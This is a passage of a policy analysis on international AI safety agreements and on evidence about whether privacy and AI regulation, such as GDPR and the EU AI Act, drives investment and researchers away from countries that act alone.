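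Trump's remarks in September suggest how Washington is likely to respond, though he made them two months before Burnham set out the four principles. Burnham seems to be looking for common ground, since he credited Trump with the word "guardrails". Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the UN speech in which he promised global standards (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*).

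China should find the first principle easy to accept, because in its own account of the Shenzhen talks it called for AI to remain "always under human control". Verification will be much harder. Chatham House judged in its March report that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to a model's parameters or training. The fourth principle could also cause trouble, since Chinese companies, like Mistral in France, let anyone, including bad actors, download many of their best models.

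Among the allies, Canada's position in September was the closest to Burnham's. The EU has the least to lose, because its law already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks and report serious incidents. A compact with similar duties would mostly bring other countries' rules closer to the EU's. For governments without such a law, what they stand to lose depends on what the standards require.

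Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China to join. That must be right for any limit on frontier development, because most of the computing power is in those two countries. Chatham House's earlier *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Middle powers could agree to share tests and incident reports without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but they could not slow the leading companies.

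### Are weak agreements worth having?

Sceptics can point out that governments and companies have easily abandoned these texts. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies announced a pledge to protect elections from AI. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. The US government renamed its safety institute in 2025 and also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so an institution created to support cooperation on safety could now be used to resist it. The institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

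Defenders of weak agreements point to the institutions and research that followed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, written by 100 experts, which gives governments a common account of the evidence even when they disagree about the danger. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the report's advisory panel, which had representatives from 30 countries, including the United States and China.

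*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The existing network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would take much longer to put into practice if governments first had to find and train inspectors.

Chatham House argues that governments in a crisis usually use arrangements they already have, so officials should draft agreements and set up channels between experts beforehand. The G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis offers some support for this. The G20 turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, and many countries have since written the board's standards into law, though it cannot bind anyone to them. Washington does not want an institution of this kind for AI.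 In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair warned finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

The testing bodies and the agreements behind them have substance, but the bodies have no authority to insist on access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, writes that the institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and that officials suspect it now depends on the American government too. The best-equipped testing body among the allies could not examine a leading model from a company that had backed government testing at Bletchley. More voluntary agreements would not fix this. A British testing law would help with models sold in Britain, but it would not reach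 a model that a company keeps for its own research in California unless Washington agreed.

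## How much investment and talent actually move

Fear of losing companies or researchers is a good reason to avoid restraint only if restraint drives them away. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that began to apply in May 2018. Ministers make the same complaint about it as about AI rules, and economists have had years to study its effects.

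Most of these studies use difference in differences, which compares the change in places where a rule applies with the change over the same period in similar places where it does not. If monthly deals fall from 100 to 90 in the EU and rise from 100 to 110 in the United States, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 deals a month. This assumes that the EU would have followed the American trend without the rule.

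### Venture capital after the EU's privacy law

Jia, Jin and Wagman examined 21,726 funding deals for European and American technology companies in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), but had only four months of data from after GDPR took effect. They extended the period to six years in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021) and found a larger fall in the number of deals. The fall was steepest in the first six months and partly lasted into 2019, when the data end.

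Two later versions of a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined which investors had pulled back. The first (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared American and European investors. The revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that do not, which makes it less likely that a general weakness in the European economy explains the result.

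| Study | Period | Estimated change in the EU relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal 39.6% smaller |
| Jia and colleagues, 2021 | 2014 to 2019 | 26.1% fewer deals a month |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% fewer deals led by American investors; 13% fewer led by Europeans, which could be chance |
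| Jin and colleagues, revised version | 2014 to 2019 | 19.2% fewer deals with American but no European investors, in data-heavy industries |

American investors kept investing in Europe. The June 2025 version found that deals combining American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly with a European investor in the lead. A Boston investor who was unable to judge whether a Berlin start-up complied with the law could still invest alongside a partner with that knowledge.

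The timing also suggests that uncertainty caused much of the damage. According to the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the effect was much smaller after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after it began to apply two years later. Large platforms such as Google and Apple did not announce how they would comply until around May 2018, and many start-ups depended on those platforms.

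These estimates probably overstate what Europe lost, because the law could also affect the American comparison group. If ten deals in the example above had moved from the EU to the United States, the EU would have lost ten deals, but the method would show a loss of 20. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names the lack of a suitable control group as a central difficulty in this research. He still concludes that most studies find that the law harmed companies.

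Jia and colleagues interpreted their results as a kind of prisoner's dilemma between countries. They expected countries that rely on foreign investors to lose the most from acting alone, and most of America's allies in AI are in that position.

The estimates became simpler and more alarming as lobbyists and commentators repeated them. In November 2018, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, cited the first working paper when it claimed that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 percent (ITIF 2018). The number probably comes from combining a 17.6 percent fall in the number of deals with a 39.6 percent fall in their size, which gives a total fall of 50.2 percent. But that fall is relative to the United States, over four months. Seven years later, ITIF (2025) wrote that venture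 investment had fallen by 26 percent relative to the United States since the law. That figure is for the number of deals, not the money invested, and comes from data that stop in 2019.

### Early estimates for the AI Act

No study can measure the AI Act's full effect because most of its high-risk rules do not apply yet. Researchers have therefore looked for effects of its announcement in April 2021, although the privacy law had little effect on investment until it began to apply.

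Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared patent applications before and after the announcement. Applications for core AI technologies rose by 98 percent in the EU and 79 percent in the United States. But they had only one year of data after the announcement, and the EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research. The comparison is good evidence against an immediate collapse in European AI research, but it provides little evidence about how the Act's duties affect companies.

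A narrower study, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026), examined approvals and patents for medical devices that use AI, and funding for start-ups. It found no lasting, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, although one of its data sources did show a difference between EU and non-EU countries.

Europe looks worse on the number of new AI start-ups, which seems to have fallen relative to the United States after 2021. This relative decline may have come from a lack of American money rather than fear of a European law, because American venture capital boomed that year and ChatGPT then set off another boom centred on San Francisco.

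Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent said they had not. These answers show that rules change products, but not how many of those companies lost investors or moved.

Clear rules can also attract investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies covered by a new EU law with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They estimated that the law raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. The gains came in later funding rounds, and early rounds showed no significant change. Crypto investors had been worried about fraud and sudden bans, so a licence may have reassured them more than it would reassure AI investors. Still,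 whether regulation attracts or deters investment evidently depends on the rule.

Future studies of the AI Act will also struggle with the investment data. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also reports that infrastructure took 65 percent of Europe's AI venture capital in 2025 by one count and 28 percent by another, a gap due mainly to a single entry in the data. Because one entry can change the figures this much, an annual rise or fall in investment is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

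### Capital, electricity and customers

Europe had far less venture capital than America before either law. Jia and colleagues put annual venture investment over the past decade at 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. Even if the privacy law had permanently cut European investment by 26 percent, which is more than the evidence supports, undoing the loss would raise the European figure only to about 0.27 percent of GDP.

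Tomić and Dragičević tried to explain the gap between EU and American spending on research and development, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute 51 percent of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48 percent to Europe's mix of industries, 34 percent to public research spending, 12 percent to the supply of venture capital and 8 percent to market size. They attribute about 2 percent to regulation, though the true figure could be zero.

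These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the causes overlap, so they give only a rough ranking. The regulation measure is a general index of how far a country's rules restrict competition and was not designed to capture privacy or AI law. Capital markets are fragmented partly because each member state has its own rules on bankruptcy and taxation. A European government could therefore correctly blame regulation for much of the gap, but the rules at fault would not be limits on AI.

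This calculation leaves out energy, which matters a great deal for data centres. Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Britain had no AI law when OpenAI paused its data centre there, citing energy costs. Permitting rules can matter too, because slow approval of a building or grid connection delays a data centre regardless of AI law.

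The size of the European market makes restraint easier for the EU. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich enough to pay for AI services, so a company usually does better to comply than to give up those customers. A company has less to lose by leaving a smaller ally, such as Canada or Australia, that regulates alone.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The United States still employs the most AI researchers. The talent-analytics firm Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors there in 2025, compared with 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to ThePrint. The count leaves out China, which trains many of the top researchers. In an older study of papers from a leading 2022 conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of top researchers had earned their first degree in China and 42 percent worked in the United States.

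But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to America has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved a year ago and 11 move now. Delays in recording moves may explain part of this sudden drop, but other data also suggest a decline.

*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni) used online professional profiles to track 1.6 million technical AI workers outside China up to September 2025. For the first time in years, more were moving from the United States to Europe than the reverse. Among workers in America who changed jobs, the share who went abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent in 2025. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that international moves by people with PhDs fell by 19 percent this year, and that English-speaking countries were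 losing ground to continental Europe.

These researchers were moving to the EU just as the AI Act took effect. The Act probably did not attract them, but it cannot have deterred them much. Differences between EU countries also suggest that the Act matters little, since it applies to all of them. Pal and colleagues describe Germany and the Netherlands as rising centres for AI researchers and engineers, while French visas for salaried workers, including those in technology, fell by nearly 16 percent in 2025.

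Tomić and Dragičević also report a net flow of AI talent from America to the EU, but their method is a poor measure of movement. They compare inventors' addresses with those of the companies that apply for the patents, so an engineer at a German company's laboratory in New Jersey would count towards that flow without moving to Germany.

American policy has become less welcoming. In 2025 the Trump administration paused interviews for student visas for several weeks, cancelled many research grants and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, although Congress rejected most of that cut. That September, it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, if the applicant was outside the country. The fee came too late to explain the moves in Pal and colleagues' data. Meanwhile, the EU promised €500 million to attract scientists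 from abroad.

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published papers at two leading AI conferences. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where they would move, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half said that a country's immigration policies mattered. Few countries had AI laws at the time, so the survey cannot show how researchers would react to a strict one. Stem cell scientists did face strict laws, and they cared more about their future colleagues than about state funding.

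A limit on training could have a larger effect than the rules studied so far, because it would remove the work that some specialists want to do. Specialists who want to build the most capable models need an employer with enormous computing power and permission to use it. American companies can already offer the computing power, along with pay that few European laboratories can match. These specialists are so few that their departure would hardly show in data on 1.6 million people.

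### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the code but also stayed in Europe.

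Companies have more often delayed products. Tomić and Dragičević note that Meta, Apple and Elon Musk have all blamed EU rules when withholding AI features or limiting the data they use. Most of these delays ended.

| Product | First release | EU release | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Use of personal data |
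| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | October 2024 | April 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |

None of these delays came from the AI Act's duties for models, which began only in August 2025. European users and businesses got access four to eighteen months late, but Europe did not lose a laboratory as a result.

Companies also warned that regulation would drive talent out of California. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a state bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, saying it could push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Fifteen months earlier, the AI Now Institute notes, Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential". Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that they feared for California's "innovation economy", and the governor vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers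 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after it was signed.

Companies that stayed were not necessarily bluffing when they threatened to leave, because SB 1047 never became law and the final AI Act was easier to comply with than some of its drafts. Altman's reversal is stronger evidence of a bluff, because it came within two days, before the EU had changed anything. The Dutch government took ASML's warnings seriously enough to spend €2.5 billion, but those warnings were about workers and infrastructure, not limits on technology.

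Industry's estimates of its own costs need similar care. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's competition rules for large platforms, equal to 355 full-time engineers. That is about 0.5 percent of Meta's roughly 74,000 employees. ITIF also says that the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024. This is about 1 percent of what the biggest of those companies planned to spend on computing clusters in 2026. Neither figure concerns AI safety rules, and neither shows how much investment would have gone to Europe without the EU's rules.

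### Would voters accept acting alone?

Ministers may also fear that voters will punish them for limits that other countries ignore. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that advocates technological leadership over China, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. But the question did not specify whether China or any other country would slow down too, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

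Climate policy is the closest subject on which researchers have studied this condition directly. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) found little support in the United States and 25 other countries for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. People were more willing to punish countries that polluted. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) found that people in America, Britain, France and Germany preferred climate agreements with more members. Together, the studies suggest that voters want other countries to join but do not insist on it.

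AI may differ from climate policy, because a country that cuts its emissions alone does not usually expect a rival to gain a military advantage. An experiment could test this by asking voters and officials whether they would support the same AI limit with and without American or Chinese participation. No one has run such an experiment on a large scale, so a minister who says the public would never accept unilateral restraint is mostly guessing.

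### Why a small effect can still decide policy

There is reasonably good evidence that the EU's privacy law reduced the number of venture deals by about a fifth relative to the United States, at least for a year and a half. The evidence on AI rules is much weaker, and there is no good estimate of what a limit on training would do. Early signs for the AI Act are mixed, and researchers have recently been moving to Europe. Ministers who promise that strict rules would drive away no investment or talent are going beyond the evidence, as are those who predict an exodus.

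The risk of losing one valuable company can also matter more to a minister than the average effect. France has one leading developer of general-purpose models, Mistral, which investors value at more than €21 billion. If a rule had a 5 percent chance of driving Mistral abroad, the expected loss would be about €1 billion in company value, even though the most likely loss would be zero. Studies of thousands of small start-ups cannot rule out a risk of that size.

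Politicians also get blamed for visible losses. If Mistral moved to California, everyone would notice and the opposition would blame the minister responsible, but nobody can point to the accident that a testing law prevented. A company can therefore influence policy by threatening to leave, even if it probably never would, because the threat is easy to make and ignoring it could end a minister's career.
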